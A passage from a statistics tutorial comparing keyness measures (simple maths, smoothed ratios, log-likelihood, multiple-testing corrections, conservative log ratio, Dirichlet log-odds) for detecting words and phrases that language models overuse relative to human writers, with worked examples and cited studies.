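| "Brannoch" | 46 | 5.5 | 1.45 | 1.045 |
| "tapestry" | 20.3 | 5.8 | 1.57 | 1.058 |
| "barely above a whisper" | 11.8 | 2.2 | 1.12 | 1.012 |
| "crucial" | 7.9 | 6.8 | 3.33 | 1.333 |
| "lanthanum" | 3 | 1.2 | 1.02 | 1.002 |
| "the" | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.089 |

With *k* = 1, "lanthanum" falls below all three tics. With *k* = 10, "crucial" and "tapestry" overtake "Brannoch". With *k* = 100, "crucial" is far ahead of everything else. With *k* = 1,000, even "the" outranks "tapestry".

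Rewriting the formula shows why:

score = 1 + (*F*₁ − *F*₂) ÷ (*F*₂ + *k*)

If *k* is close to 0, the last term is the difference divided by the human frequency, so words are ranked by their frequency ratios. If *k* is much larger than any word's frequency, the denominator is nearly the same for every word, so words are ranked by their differences. Between these extremes, *k* determines how frequent the words near the top of the list tend to be. For example, a word that never occurs in human text scores 2 only if the model uses it *k* times per million words. With *k* = 100, a rare name or phrase is unlikely to rank near the top.

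Sketch Engine, the commercial corpus tool that uses the score, recommends changing *k* by factors of ten, because smaller changes rarely have a noticeable effect. It gives the example of "shard", which occurs 0.31 times per million words in one British corpus and 0.17 times in another. The plain ratio is 1.85, but with *k* = 1 the score is 1.12.

Kilgarriff compared student essays in the arts and humanities with those in the social sciences, using two values of *k*. With *k* = 10, the top 15 words mostly concerned subject matter, such as "poem", "historian" and "narrator". With *k* = 1,000, they included "his", "he", "she", "her" and "my", which reflected a grammatical difference between the two groups. Only "god" was in both lists. He set the default at 100, but Sketch Engine now uses 1.

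A researcher looking for verbal tics needs more than one value of *k*. A small *k* ranks vivid phrases and unusual words highest, so finding overused common words requires a larger one. With *k* = 100, however, "barely above a whisper" scores 1.12, close to the 1.09 for "the".

Evert includes simple maths in the manual only because Sketch Engine is popular, and finds no convincing mathematical justification for it. Kilgarriff argues in its defence that the more sophisticated statistics test whether words occur at random, which nobody believes, so their sophistication has no value. He also likes that users can choose the frequency range, since different research questions call for different lists.

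A more practical weakness is that *k* does not adjust for how much text the researcher counted. If both corpora were 100 times larger, "tapestry" might occur 6,000 times in the model corpus and 2,000 times in the human one. The true ratio would then almost certainly be close to 30, but with *k* = 1 the score would still be 20.3. Simple maths therefore lowers the scores of rare words even when the evidence for them is strong.

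Words concentrated in a few texts, like "Brannoch", need a separate correction. In his essay test, Kilgarriff replaced the raw counts with an adjusted frequency that gives such words less weight.

### Add-half smoothing in 34 languages

Juzek used a ratio with add-half smoothing to compare how journalists and GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, finished the same news sentences. The sentences came from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with up to 100,000 for each of 34 languages.

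He counted the 12-word windows that contained each word, not its occurrences, so that a word would not get a higher score because a single continuation repeated it. If a word appears in *c* of *N* windows, its smoothed share of windows, or *prevalence*, is

(*c* + ½) ÷ (*N* + 1)

Juzek's score, the log prevalence ratio, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the model's prevalence to the human prevalence. *N* is about the same for the model and human text, so the added halves do not favour the model. He also gave a score of 0 to any word that appeared in fewer than 20 of the model's windows, which rules out cases like "lanthanum".

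"Emphasize" has counts of 5,180 and 16, so its smoothed ratio is 5,180.5 ÷ 16.5 = 314 and its score, the natural logarithm of that ratio, is 5.75. "Additionally" has counts of 421 and 0, which give a ratio of 421.5 ÷ 0.5 = 843 and a score of 6.74, the highest in English.

Similar meanings recurred across unrelated languages. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the 200 highest-scoring content words in 24 of the 34 languages, nouns meaning "importance" or "priority" in 20, and adjectives meaning "innovative" in 18. The English results also agreed well with earlier work on scientific writing, as the model overused 22 of the 27 items on a published list of AI-associated words.

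Juzek next looked for the 20 highest-scoring words of each language in published news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their combined frequency rose in 26 languages and fell in eight, with an average change of +15.1%. It rose 70.8% in German and 25.5% in English but fell 33.2% in Persian. Words that the model and the journalists had used equally often fell in frequency by 4.5% on average. The mix of news sources in the collection changes from year to year, and Juzek does not claim that chatbots caused the increases.

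The ranking was stable across random samples of sentences, with a rank correlation of about 0.96 for the English lists, where 1 would mean an identical order. It changed more when he used a different model. The correlation was 0.85 with Anthropic's Claude Haiku and only 0.46 with Google's Gemini, so a large part of the list is specific to OpenAI's models.

These correlations cover thousands of words, and the ranks of the top few are much less stable. As Juzek notes, many of the most overused items are extremely rare in the matched human text. Seven of the top ten English words had a human count of 0, and two had a count of 1. If one journalist's continuation had contained "additionally", the word's ratio would have been 281, below that of "emphasize". One human occurrence of "revolutionize" would have moved it from third place to tenth or lower.

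A larger sample of human text suggests that some of the zeros are misleading. In Juzek's wider collection of English news from 2020 and 2021, "additionally" occurred 15.2 times per million words. At that rate, the 1.2 million words in the human windows should have contained about 18 occurrences. They contained none, probably because "additionally" usually opens a sentence and the human continuation stops at the end of the sentence, while the model could start a new one. Dividing the model's rate by the rate in the wider collection gives a ratio of roughly 23 instead of 843. The same calculation gives about 36 instead of 119 for "revolutionize", and about 240 instead of 314 for "emphasize". These ratios are rough because the contexts are no longer matched, but the finding for "emphasize" is clearly more secure.

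Processing errors can also create zeros. All of the top ten Spanish words had a human count of 0, and six of them were plurals such as "empresas" ("companies") and "estudios" ("studies"). Juzek's program was supposed to count plurals together with their singulars, but it probably merged them inconsistently, since journalists writing in Spanish almost certainly used the word for companies. Juzek acknowledges occasional such inconsistencies, and the seventh word on the English list is "streamlin", without its final "e".

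His main result does not depend on these cases. When he required the top 20 words of each language to occur at least once in the human writing, the average increase in published news was 13.8%. With minimums of five and ten occurrences, it was 10.2% and 11.5%.

Juzek also ranked the English words by the difference in prevalence. That list begins with "and", "the" and "this". "The" appeared in 54,692 model windows and 47,458 human ones, a ratio of only 1.15. "Emphasize" is fourth, and is the only word in the top ten by both measures when all parts of speech are included. "Importance", "authority" and "aim" are further down.

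Kilgarriff's method offers a compromise between these two lists. Adding 100 to all of Juzek's counts gives "emphasize" a score of 45.5, "importance" 16.6, "aim" 13.0, "authority" 8.8 and "additionally" 5.2. "Revolutionize" drops to 1.6 and "the" stays at 1.15. The words from the two lists that now score highest are those the model uses often and far more often than journalists do.

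## Log-likelihood, false positives and confidence limits

Significance statistics, unlike frequency ratios, take the amount of data into account. They measure how badly a word's counts in model and human text fit the *null hypothesis* that the model and human writers use the word equally often.

### Expected counts and chi-squared

If the null hypothesis is true, a word's occurrences should divide between the two corpora roughly in proportion to their sizes. The *expected counts* are therefore

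- model corpus: *E*₁ = (*a* + *b*) × *n*₁ ÷ (*n*₁ + *n*₂)
- human corpus: *E*₂ = (*a* + *b*) × *n*₂ ÷ (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

In the running example, the model corpus contains one-eleventh of all the words. "Crucial" occurs 900 times in total, so if it were equally frequent in both corpora, about 81.8 occurrences would be in the model corpus and 818.2 in the human corpus. The observed counts are 400 in the model corpus and 500 in the human corpus.

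The *chi-squared* statistic is the older way to measure this misfit. For each of the four cells in the two-by-two table, it takes the difference between the observed count *O* and the expected count *E*, squares it and divides by *E*:

χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² ÷ *E*

The two cells for "crucial" contribute 1,237.4 and 123.7. The two cells for all other words together add 0.1, so the total is 1,361.

Researchers usually convert the statistic into a *p-value*, the probability of a misfit at least this large if the null hypothesis were true. For a two-by-two table, a chi-squared value above 3.84 means *p* is below 0.05, and one above 10.83 means *p* is below 0.001.

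### Dunning's case for log-likelihood

The conversion to a p-value treats the counts as normally distributed (following a bell curve). This works well for common words but fails badly for rare ones. "Lanthanum" occurs twice, both times in the model corpus, where its expected count is 0.18. This gives a chi-squared value of 20 and a p-value of about one in 130,000, but the actual chance of both occurrences being in the model corpus is one in 121.

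*Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* (Dunning, 1993) showed how badly the normal distribution underestimates the probability of seeing a rare word. If a word has an expected count of 0.1 in a 100-word passage, the normal distribution makes a single occurrence look about 40 times less likely than it is. If the expected count is 0.01, the error is a factor of about 4 × 10²⁰. Because the error varies so much, no fixed correction can repair it. Many ordinary words are rare enough to be affected. "Headache", "tall" and "winter" each occurred fewer than five times in half a million words of Reuters news.

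To test log-likelihood as an alternative to chi-squared, Dunning took 31,777 words of financial text from the Union Bank of Switzerland and looked for words that occurred next to each other more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Of the 2,693 pairs he analysed, only 11 were common enough for a valid chi-squared test, and all of those contained "the". Almost all the pairs with the highest chi-squared scores occurred only once, including the misspelt "sees posibilities". Log-likelihood put "the swiss", "can be", "previous year" and "mineral water" near the top. Dunning judged the lists by how natural the pairs seemed, but the difference between them is clear.

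His alternative, the *log-likelihood statistic*, compares two explanations of the counts. Either the model and human writers use the word at the same frequency, or each has its own. For each explanation, we find the frequencies that make the observed counts most probable. The likelihood ratio λ is the probability of the counts under a shared frequency divided by their probability under separate frequencies, and the statistic is −2 ln λ. It is never negative, because separate frequencies always fit at least as well as a shared one, and it grows as the shared frequency fits worse.

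Dunning (1998), in *Finding Structure in Text, Genome and Other Symbolic Sequences*, his doctoral thesis, writes the same statistic as a sum over all the cells of the table, equivalent to 2 Σ *O* ln(*O* ÷ *E*). Keyword programs often keep only the two cells for the word itself:

*G*² = 2 × [*a* ln(*a* ÷ *E*₁) + *b* ln(*b* ÷ *E*₂)]

If a count is zero, its term is zero, so words missing from the human corpus need no special treatment. For "crucial", the calculation is:

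1. 400 ÷ 81.8 = 4.889, whose natural logarithm is 1.587. Multiplying by 400 gives 634.8.
2. 500 ÷ 818.2 = 0.611, whose natural logarithm is −0.492. Multiplying by 500 gives −246.2.
3. The sum is 388.5, and doubling it gives a *G*² of 777.

Leaving out the other two cells changes the score little. They would add 0.1 for "crucial" and about 24 for "the", which is common enough for the rest of the vocabulary to affect its score.

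| Item | Expected model count | Observed model count | Chi-squared | *G*² | *G*² per occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "crucial" | 81.8 | 400 | 1,361 | 777 | 0.86 |
| "the" | 55,455 | 60,000 | 434 | 400 | 0.0007 |
| "Brannoch" | 4.1 | 45 | 450 | 216 | 4.8 |
| "tapestry" | 7.3 | 60 | 421 | 202 | 2.5 |
| "barely above a whisper" | 1.2 | 12 | 109 | 51 | 3.9 |
| "lanthanum" | 0.18 | 2 | 20 | 9.6 | 4.8 |

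In large samples, *G*² has the same thresholds as chi-squared. It is much more accurate than chi-squared for rare words, but still not exact. The score of 9.6 for "lanthanum" corresponds to a p-value of about one in 500, which makes the evidence look roughly four times as strong as it is. Kilgarriff mentions that the computational linguist Ted Pedersen later used Fisher's exact test to calculate such probabilities directly.

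### Why common words score high

The last column of the table divides each *G*² by the word's total number of occurrences in the two corpora. When the corpus sizes are fixed, this figure depends only on the frequency ratio and ranks the overused words in the same order. *G*² is this figure multiplied by the number of occurrences, so a very common word can score high even if its excess is tiny. "The" has a *G*² of only 0.0007 per occurrence but ranks second because it occurs 610,000 times. "Tapestry" ranks fourth, although its *G*² per occurrence is over 3,000 times as large.

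For the same reason, *G*² doubles when both corpora double in size and the relative frequencies stay the same. "Tapestry" would then score 403 and "the" 800, while their frequency ratios would stay at 30 and 1.09. A large *G*² can therefore result from a large difference, a small difference in a very common word, or a lot of text.

An early study of model-written essays shows the effect on real counts. For Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ArguGPT*, seven OpenAI models, ranging from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT model, wrote argumentative essays on the same subjects as human writers, most of whom were learning English. The researchers then ranked trigrams by log-likelihood. These are some of the trigrams that the models used more often:

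| Rank | Trigram | Count in 3,338 machine essays | Count in 3,415 human essays | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "i believe that" | 2,056 | 207 | 1,987.2 |
| 2 | "can lead to" | 1,152 | 32 | 1,488.6 |
| 6 | "be able to" | 1,296 | 311 | 775.3 |
| 10 | "this can lead" | 364 | 2 | 528.2 |
| 20 | "skills and knowledge" | 292 | 4 | 404.3 |

"This can lead" has 182 times as many occurrences in the machine essays as in the human ones, but it ranks below "be able to", which has only about four times as many. A ranking by frequency ratio would reverse their order. The top of the list is still useful, since "i believe that" is very common and about ten times as frequent in the machine essays. English teachers who examined samples of the essays thought that machines seldom wrote "I" or "I think". They were right about "I think", but the list shows that they missed "I believe that".

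The pooled list combines models that differ widely. Text-davinci-001 used "i believe that" 503 times in 509 essays, whereas GPT-2 used it 31 times in 284. Some of the contrast between models and humans comes from the human writers. The phrase they overused most was "more and more", and Liu and colleagues found that in one part of the corpus, students whose first language was Chinese or French used it most.

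### Words are not independent draws

Dunning's argument concerns rare words, while Kilgarriff's objection to significance tests matters most for words that occur thousands of times. These tests assume that each word in a corpus is a separate random draw, but people choose words to express a meaning. He concluded that the null hypothesis is never true of language. With enough text, a test will reject it for almost any word, so a significant result may reflect only the size of the corpus.

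He compares this with looking for links between purchases in supermarkets. There is no obvious reason for people who buy cat food to be more or less likely to buy shoe polish, and a thousand shopping trips would probably reveal no connection. But some trivial connection is bound to exist, perhaps through the weather or the day of the week, and a billion trips would probably reveal it. In the British National Corpus, "cat food" occurs 66 times and "the" about six million times. Tests will therefore find significant patterns almost everywhere for "the" and very rarely for "cat food", regardless of which patterns are interesting.

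His experiment with two random halves of the corpus, described earlier, supports the objection. Both halves contained the same kind of writing, but the average departure from an even split exceeded the 0.5% significance threshold in every frequency band among the 10,240 most common words.

Kilgarriff saw the same problem in Hofland and Johansson's 1982 comparison of British and American English, which marked nearly all the common words as significantly different between the two. He would not have been surprised if a common word marked as British had come out as American in a repeat with new texts.

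In Kilgarriff's experiment, the average departure for the ten most common words was about 37.5 times what independent draws would produce. If "the" varied that much in the running example, its *G*² of 400 would shrink to roughly 10.7, just short of the threshold for *p* below 0.001. This correction is too severe, because his texts had at least 20,000 words each and those in the example average 500, and a subject or a writer's habits can affect the counts more in longer texts. Still, a *G*² in the hundreds for a very common word is much weaker evidence than its p-value suggests.

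Dunning anticipated part of the objection in 1993. He acknowledged that neighbouring words depend on each other and that a word's frequency changes with the topic, but he thought the assumptions worked reasonably well in practice. He also wrote that he wanted the score to bring out the strongest associations, not to test whether two words were independent, since they generally are not. A ranking can do that even if its p-values are wrong. But the errors are uneven, so in a search for tics, the common words for which the independence assumption fails worst rank too high.

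The linguist Stefan Gries replied to Kilgarriff in the next article of the same journal. He summarized his reply in a mailing-list message, *Help in Applying Appropriate Statistical Test and Its Interpretation* (Gries, 2010), saying that p-values sometimes work exactly as they should once researchers correct them for the number of tests. The correction removes many chance results, but it can't remove "the" from the running example, because the word's score of 400 is far above any reasonable corrected threshold.

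Koplenig (2019), in *Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics*, rejects Kilgarriff's reasoning. He argues that it does not matter that people choose words deliberately, because a test requires only that the researcher select the sample at random from the population of interest. Corpora fail this requirement because their compilers aim for a balanced variety of texts and do not draw at random from everything that people have written or said. Koplenig therefore goes further than Kilgarriff and concludes that linguists should abandon significance tests altogether.

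His argument is weaker for the model corpus than for the human one. A researcher can have a model answer the same prompts as often as necessary, and the answers are then a random sample of what it writes for those prompts. But each draw is a whole output, while the tests assume that each draw is a single word. The prompts are also not a random sample, because somebody chose them.

### Testing many candidates

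Even if every p-value were accurate, a search for tics would produce false positives because it tests so many words. If a researcher tested 100,000 words and phrases that the model and human writers used equally often, and accepted any with *p* below 0.001, about 100 would pass by chance. Roughly half of those would look overused by the model and the rest underused.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With an error rate of 0.05 and 100,000 candidates, each candidate must have a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 100,000 = 0.0000005. This limits the chance of any false positives in the whole search to 5%. For *G*², the threshold rises from 10.8 to about 25.3. "Barely above a whisper" passes with a *G*² of 51, and "lanthanum" fails.

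The correction also rejects many tics that are real but rare. A phrase that occurs five times in the model corpus and never in the human one has an exact p-value of about 0.000006, or one in 161,051. That would be convincing if the researcher had suspected the phrase in advance, but it is not enough when the phrase is one of 100,000 candidates.

Controlling the *false discovery rate* is less strict. It limits the share of false positives among the accepted words, on average, instead of the chance that there are any. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, works as follows:

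1. Sort the *m* candidates by p-value, with the smallest first.
2. Choose an acceptable share of false positives *q*, such as 5%.
3. Find the last candidate whose p-value is no larger than its rank × *q* ÷ *m*.
4. Accept that candidate and all those before it.

Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 candidates have p-values of 0.001 or less. The limit for the candidate ranked 2,000th is 2,000 × 0.05 ÷ 100,000 = 0.001, so the procedure accepts all 2,000, including the phrase with five occurrences. About 100 of them may be false, as before, but they are now 5% of the list rather than all of it.

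The false discovery rate suits an exploratory search, where someone reads the candidates and can discard a few bad ones. Bonferroni is better when a program acts on the list without human review, for example by suppressing every word on it. *Compute best-practice keyness measures*, the manual for Evert's program, describes Bonferroni as highly conservative but considers that useful, because keyword studies test so many candidates on so much text.

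Neither method can correct p-values that are wrong to begin with. The test assumes that the 45 occurrences of "Brannoch" are independent. On that assumption, the chance that all of them would be in the model corpus is about one in 10⁴⁷, so the name passes either correction. The methods also don't measure the size of an excess, so "the" passes too.

### Evert's conservative log ratio

A weakness of combining the log ratio with a significance filter, the compromise described earlier, is that a word just above the threshold keeps its full ratio. For example, a phrase that occurs seven times in the model corpus and never in the human one passes the Bonferroni threshold, and with 0.5 added to each count its ratio is 150, five times the ratio for "tapestry". Evert found that the filter hardly reduced the log ratio's preference for rare words.

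In his thesis, Dunning maintained that no statistic could measure both the strength of an association and the certainty that it was real. Evert proposes a score that combines the two by reporting the smallest excess that is plausible given the data. This is the lower end of a *confidence interval*, a range of values reasonably compatible with the counts. The interval is wider for rarer words, so their scores fall further below the observed ratio.

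The procedure for each candidate is:

1. Treat the word's *a* + *b* occurrences as trials, and count the *a* occurrences in the model corpus as successes.
2. Divide 0.05 by the number of candidates *m* to get α, the Bonferroni-adjusted error rate.
3. Compute an exact binomial confidence interval, known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, for the share of the word's occurrences that belong to the model. Call its limits π₋ and π₊. The lower limit is the share at which *a* or more successes would have a probability of exactly α/2.
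4. Convert each limit π into a log ratio with the formula log₂[*n*₂π ÷ (*n*₁(1 − π))].
5. If the resulting interval includes 0, which means equal use, the score is 0. Otherwise the score is the limit nearer to 0.

For overused words, the score is the lower confidence limit. For words that people use more than the model does, both limits are negative and the score is the upper limit.

The exact calculation is simplest for an item that never occurs in the human corpus. If the model used it *f* times and its true share was π, the chance that all *f* occurrences would be in the model corpus is π to the power *f*. Setting this equal to α/2 gives

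π₋ = (α/2)^(1/*f*)

With 100,000 candidates, α/2 is 0.00000025. "Brannoch" occurs 45 times, so its lower limit is 0.713. The human corpus is ten times as large as the model corpus, so the frequency ratio at that limit is 10 × 0.713 ÷ 0.287 = 24.9, and its base-2 logarithm is about 4.6. "Lanthanum" occurs twice, which gives a lower limit of 0.0005 and a ratio of 0.005, so its interval includes equal use and its score is 0.

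| Item | Observed log ratio | Frequency ratio at the lower limit | Conservative log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Brannoch" | infinite | 24.9 | 4.6 |
| "tapestry" | 4.91 | 8.8 | 3.1 |
| "crucial" | 3 | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| "barely above a whisper" | 6.91 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| "the" | 0.13 | 1.07 | 0.09 |
| "lanthanum" | infinite | 0.005 | 0 |

All three tics now rank well above "the" and "lanthanum". The score can be calculated for a human count of zero without inventing a value, and it has a built-in minimum count. With these corpora and 100,000 candidates, an item missing from the human corpus must occur at least seven times in the model corpus to score above 0. At seven occurrences it scores 0.4, far below "tapestry", although its smoothed ratio of 150 is much higher than that of "tapestry".

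Unlike Kilgarriff's simple maths, the score also rises with more evidence. If both corpora were 100 times larger, "tapestry" would score about 4.7, close to its observed log ratio of 4.91. "The" would rise only from 0.09 to 0.12, because the lower limit can't exceed the observed ratio, however much data there is.

A conservative score tends to understate the size of the excess. The lower limit for "barely above a whisper" is a ratio of 3, but the true ratio is probably much higher. The score also depends on how many candidates the researcher tests. If the list grew from 100,000 items to 10 million, as it could when a program adds every four-word phrase, the score for "barely above a whisper" would fall from 1.6 to 0.9 even if the phrase's counts stayed the same. Scores from searches of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

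Tools can also use different formulas under the same score name. Evert reported in 2022 that CQPweb, a web-based corpus tool, was using an earlier version of the formula with known problems. The R program also has a one-sided variant, which keeps negative lower limits instead of setting them to 0. According to the manual, this can help with small data sets, where researchers may want to examine candidates that did not reach significance.

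"Brannoch" still ranks first, because the interval is calculated as if its 45 occurrences were independent, when they all come from three stories. *Clustering in the data affects statistical uncertainty intervals* (2025) warns that an inadequate analysis of corpus data can create unrealistic expectations about what repeating the study would find. The interval implies that the model almost certainly uses "Brannoch" at least 25 times as often as people do, but a new set of prompts might not produce the name. Evert recommends counting the texts that contain a word where suitable, which would reduce the count for "Brannoch" to 3 and its score to 0.

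## Log-odds with a Dirichlet prior

Log-odds with a Dirichlet prior is an older method than Evert's conservative log ratio. Both scores reflect the size of a difference and how certain it is. Evert's uses the low end of a confidence interval, while the older method divides the estimated difference by its standard error. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn developed it in *Fightin' Words* (2008) to find the words that distinguish Democrats from Republicans in the US Senate. Researchers now use it on the output of language models.

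### Deriving the score

The method treats each word in a corpus as an independent draw from a vocabulary in which every item has a fixed probability π. The resulting counts follow a *multinomial* distribution. The researcher knows the counts but not the probabilities, and wants to compare an item's probability in model text with its probability in human text.

Before looking at the counts, the researcher states which probabilities to expect. The *Dirichlet distribution* is convenient for this because it describes sets of probabilities that add up to 1. It has one positive number, α, for each item. An item's expected probability is its α divided by α₀, the sum of all the alphas, and a larger α₀ expresses more confidence in the expectations. (This α is unrelated to the error rate in Evert's method.)

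Bayes' rule then multiplies this prior by the probability of the data. For an item that occurs *y* times, the prior contributes π to the power α − 1 and the data contribute π to the power *y*. The product has π to the power *y* + α − 1, which is another Dirichlet distribution with *y* + α in place of α. The average probability under the new distribution is

(*y* + α) ÷ (*n* + α₀)

The prior therefore has the same effect as adding α₀ imaginary words to the corpus, α of which are the item in question, which is why the alphas are called pseudo-counts.

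Let *y*₁ and *y*₂ be the model and human counts, which earlier formulas called *a* and *b*. The smoothed log-odds ratio is

δ = ln[(*y*₁ + α) ÷ (*n*₁ + α₀ − *y*₁ − α)] − ln[(*y*₂ + α) ÷ (*n*₂ + α₀ − *y*₂ − α)]

Its variance, the square of the standard error, is approximately

1/(*y*₁ + α) + 1/(*y*₂ + α)

This variance is the square of the standard error given earlier for the odds ratio, with pseudo-counts added and the two tiny terms for all other words left out. The approximation assumes the counts are much larger than the pseudo-counts. The final score is the *z-score*, δ divided by the square root of the variance.

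For the running example, suppose a researcher uses a prior of 1,000,000 pseudo-words with the same mix of words as the two corpora pooled. "Crucial" makes up 900 of the 11,000,000 pooled words, so its α is 81.8. The calculation is:

1. Add the prior to both corpora. The model corpus now has 481.8 occurrences in 2,000,000 words, and the human corpus has 581.8 in 11,000,000.
2. Divide the model's odds by the human odds, which gives 4.56. The natural logarithm is 1.516.
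3. Add 1/481.8 and 1/581.8 to get a variance of 0.00379. The standard error is its square root, 0.0616.
4. Divide 1.516 by 0.0616 to get a z-score of 24.6.

### Three separate ingredients

Descriptions of the method often conflate three steps: adding pseudo-counts, making them proportional to each item's expected frequency, and dividing by the standard error. Monroe and colleagues call a prior with proportional pseudo-counts *informative*. A *flat* prior gives every item the same pseudo-count.

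The table shows each step separately. The flat prior adds 0.01 to the count of each item in a vocabulary of 100,000, and the proportional prior is the pooled prior of 1,000,000 pseudo-words.

| Item | Log-odds ratio, flat | Log-odds ratio, proportional | z-score, flat | z-score, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "crucial" | 2.08 | 1.52 | 31.0 | 24.6 |
| "the" | 0.09 | 0.05 | 21.2 | 15.7 |
| "tapestry" | 3.40 | 2.61 | 13.2 | 11.5 |
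| "Brannoch" | 10.71 | 4.19 | 1.1 | 8.1 |
| "barely above a whisper" | 4.78 | 3.50 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| "lanthanum" | 7.60 | 4.19 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Adding flat pseudo-counts makes every score finite but leaves "Brannoch" and "lanthanum" at the top, as add-half smoothing did.

Making the pseudo-counts proportional reduces the largest ratios most. The ratio for "crucial" falls from 8 to 4.6, the ratio for "barely above a whisper" falls from 120 to 33, and every item missing from the human corpus gets a ratio of 66. The order stays the same, except that the two missing items tie. With a pooled prior, the smoothed ratio of any uncommon item depends only on its original ratio, so an item that occurs twice in the model corpus and never in the human corpus gets the same ratio as one that occurs 45 times in the model corpus and never in the human corpus.

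Dividing by the standard error is the only step that accounts for the amount of evidence. It moves "crucial" to the top and "lanthanum" to the bottom. It also moves "the" from last place to second, because its 610,000 occurrences make its standard error extremely small.

The proportional prior matters again once the researcher divides by the standard error. Compared with the flat prior, it lowers the z-score of "the" by 26%, "crucial" by 21% and "tapestry" by 13%, and slightly raises that of "barely above a whisper". It therefore penalizes very common words with small excesses, but in this example not enough to put "the" below "tapestry". The order is the same as for log-likelihood, except that "tapestry" is above "Brannoch".

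Some papers and programs use the method's name without implementing all three steps. The formula that Wan and colleagues print, discussed earlier, is one example. In the tutorial *Classy words*, Kessler, who developed a text-comparison program, warns of another common error, adding an item's own pseudo-count but leaving the other pseudo-counts out of the corpus total. If each of 100,000 vocabulary items has a pseudo-count of 0.5, the omitted pseudo-counts total about 50,000 words, or 5% of the model corpus in the running example.

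### The Senate speeches

Monroe and colleagues tested the scores on Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. They reduced words to stems, so "baby" and "babies" both became "babi", and compared the counts for the two parties.

The simplest score, the raw difference in counts, classed "the", "of" and "and" as Republican words because Republicans spoke more on the subject. The difference of proportions corrected for this and revealed some real contrasts, with Republicans talking about babies and Democrats about women, but function words still dominated. "To" led the Democratic list, which also included "my", "and" and "for", while the Republican list included "the", "of", "not" and "be".

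Monroe and colleagues objected to the common remedy of deleting function words before scoring, because the function word "her" has obvious political content in a debate about abortion. Deletion also leaves in other common words, such as "Senate", which looked like a Democratic word only because its frequency varied by chance.

Ratios had the opposite problem of favoring obscure words. The odds of a Republican using "babi" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which is informative, but the odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat. Words that only one party used had infinite log-odds ratios. When the researchers kept these words, the top Democratic words included "bankruptci" and "ratifi", and the top Republican words included "industri" and "40". When they dropped them, other obscure words rose to the top, including "treati" and "abroad" for the Democrats and "subsid"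 and "cell" for the Republicans. Adding a small constant to the counts did not help.

Dividing by the standard error changed the lists most. The z-scores gave prominence to words about women and their right to choose on the Democratic side, and to words about babies and the details of one abortion procedure on the Republican side. Some function words, including "the", "of", "be", "not" and "my", remained prominent.

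Finally, the researchers replaced the flat prior with one based on word frequencies in Senate speeches on all topics. They set its size to 500 words per party per day, roughly the average number of words each party said about a topic. "The", "you", "not", "of" and "be" dropped out of the top 20 Republican words, and "aliv", "infant", "brutal", "brain" and "necessari" entered. Fewer words also passed the significance threshold.

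The lists clearly improved, but Monroe and colleagues had no independent list of correct answers, so they judged the results by whether the words matched what is known about the parties' positions. Obscure words can also have real content. For example, "bankruptci" was on the Democratic list because Senator Charles Schumer had proposed stopping abortion clinic protesters from using bankruptcy to escape fines. Monroe and colleagues did not deny the connection, but argued that such words were not the most important in the debate.

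### Setting most differences to exactly zero

A Dirichlet prior shrinks differences but leaves every word with some score, so the researcher still has to decide where to end the list. To address this, Monroe and colleagues proposed a *Laplace prior*, which has a sharp peak at zero. It applies to the difference between a word's log-odds in one group and its log-odds in the pooled text.

The peak works like a penalty that rises by the same amount for each unit of difference, even near zero. If a small departure from zero would improve the fit to the data by less than it adds to the penalty, the best estimate is exactly zero. In the abortion debate, the estimates for most words were zero. The words with the largest differences included "women", "woman", "decis" and "famili" for Democrats and "kill", "babi", "procedur" and "child" for Republicans. These scores are the estimated differences, not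 divided by a standard error.

The researchers also ran the method on speeches congratulating home-state sports teams, where they expected no partisan language. It found only a handful of words with very small differences between the parties, such as "football", which was very slightly Republican. This test is stronger evidence that the method works than a plausible-looking word list, because the researchers knew the right answer in advance.

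In a search for tics, the penalty acts roughly as a minimum number of excess occurrences, because a word's difference stays at zero unless its count departs from the expected count by more than the penalty. With a penalty of 20 in the running example, "barely above a whisper" scores zero because it occurs 12 times in the model corpus and the pooled frequency predicts 1.2, an excess of only 10.8. "Lanthanum" also scores zero. "The" has an excess of about 4,500 occurrences, so it gets a nonzero score even though its estimated frequency is only 8% above the pooled one.

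The method is therefore better for finding a short list of frequent tics than for finding rare phrases. It also takes much more computation than the Dirichlet version, which needs only a formula.

### The size of the prior

The next table shows the z-scores for pooled priors of different sizes.

| Item | 10,000 pseudo-words | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
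| "crucial" | 30.9 | 30.1 | 24.6 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| "the" | 21.4 | 20.6 | 15.7 | 7.7 | 2.8 |
| "tapestry" | 13.1 | 12.9 | 11.5 | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| "Brannoch" | 1.9 | 4.4 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| "barely above a whisper" | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| "lanthanum" | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The prior's effect depends on its size relative to each corpus. With 1,000,000 pseudo-words, the prior is as large as the model corpus, so each smoothed frequency in the model text is halfway between the observed frequency and the expected one. The human corpus is ten times as large, so its frequencies move only one-eleventh of the way. Monroe and colleagues found the same dependence in Senate speeches. A prior of a given size had almost no effect on the estimates for topics with a great deal of speech, such as defence after the invasion of Iraq, but dominated them for topics with very little.

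A larger prior lowers most z-scores, but it does not keep pushing rare words down the list. "Brannoch" rises from fifth place to draw level with "tapestry" at 10,000,000 pseudo-words and is slightly ahead at 100,000,000. As the prior grows, the pseudo-counts make up a larger share of each variance, and the ranking by z-score approaches a ranking by the excess count divided by the square root of the expected count. Chi-squared produces the same ranking and, as Dunning showed, overrates rare words.

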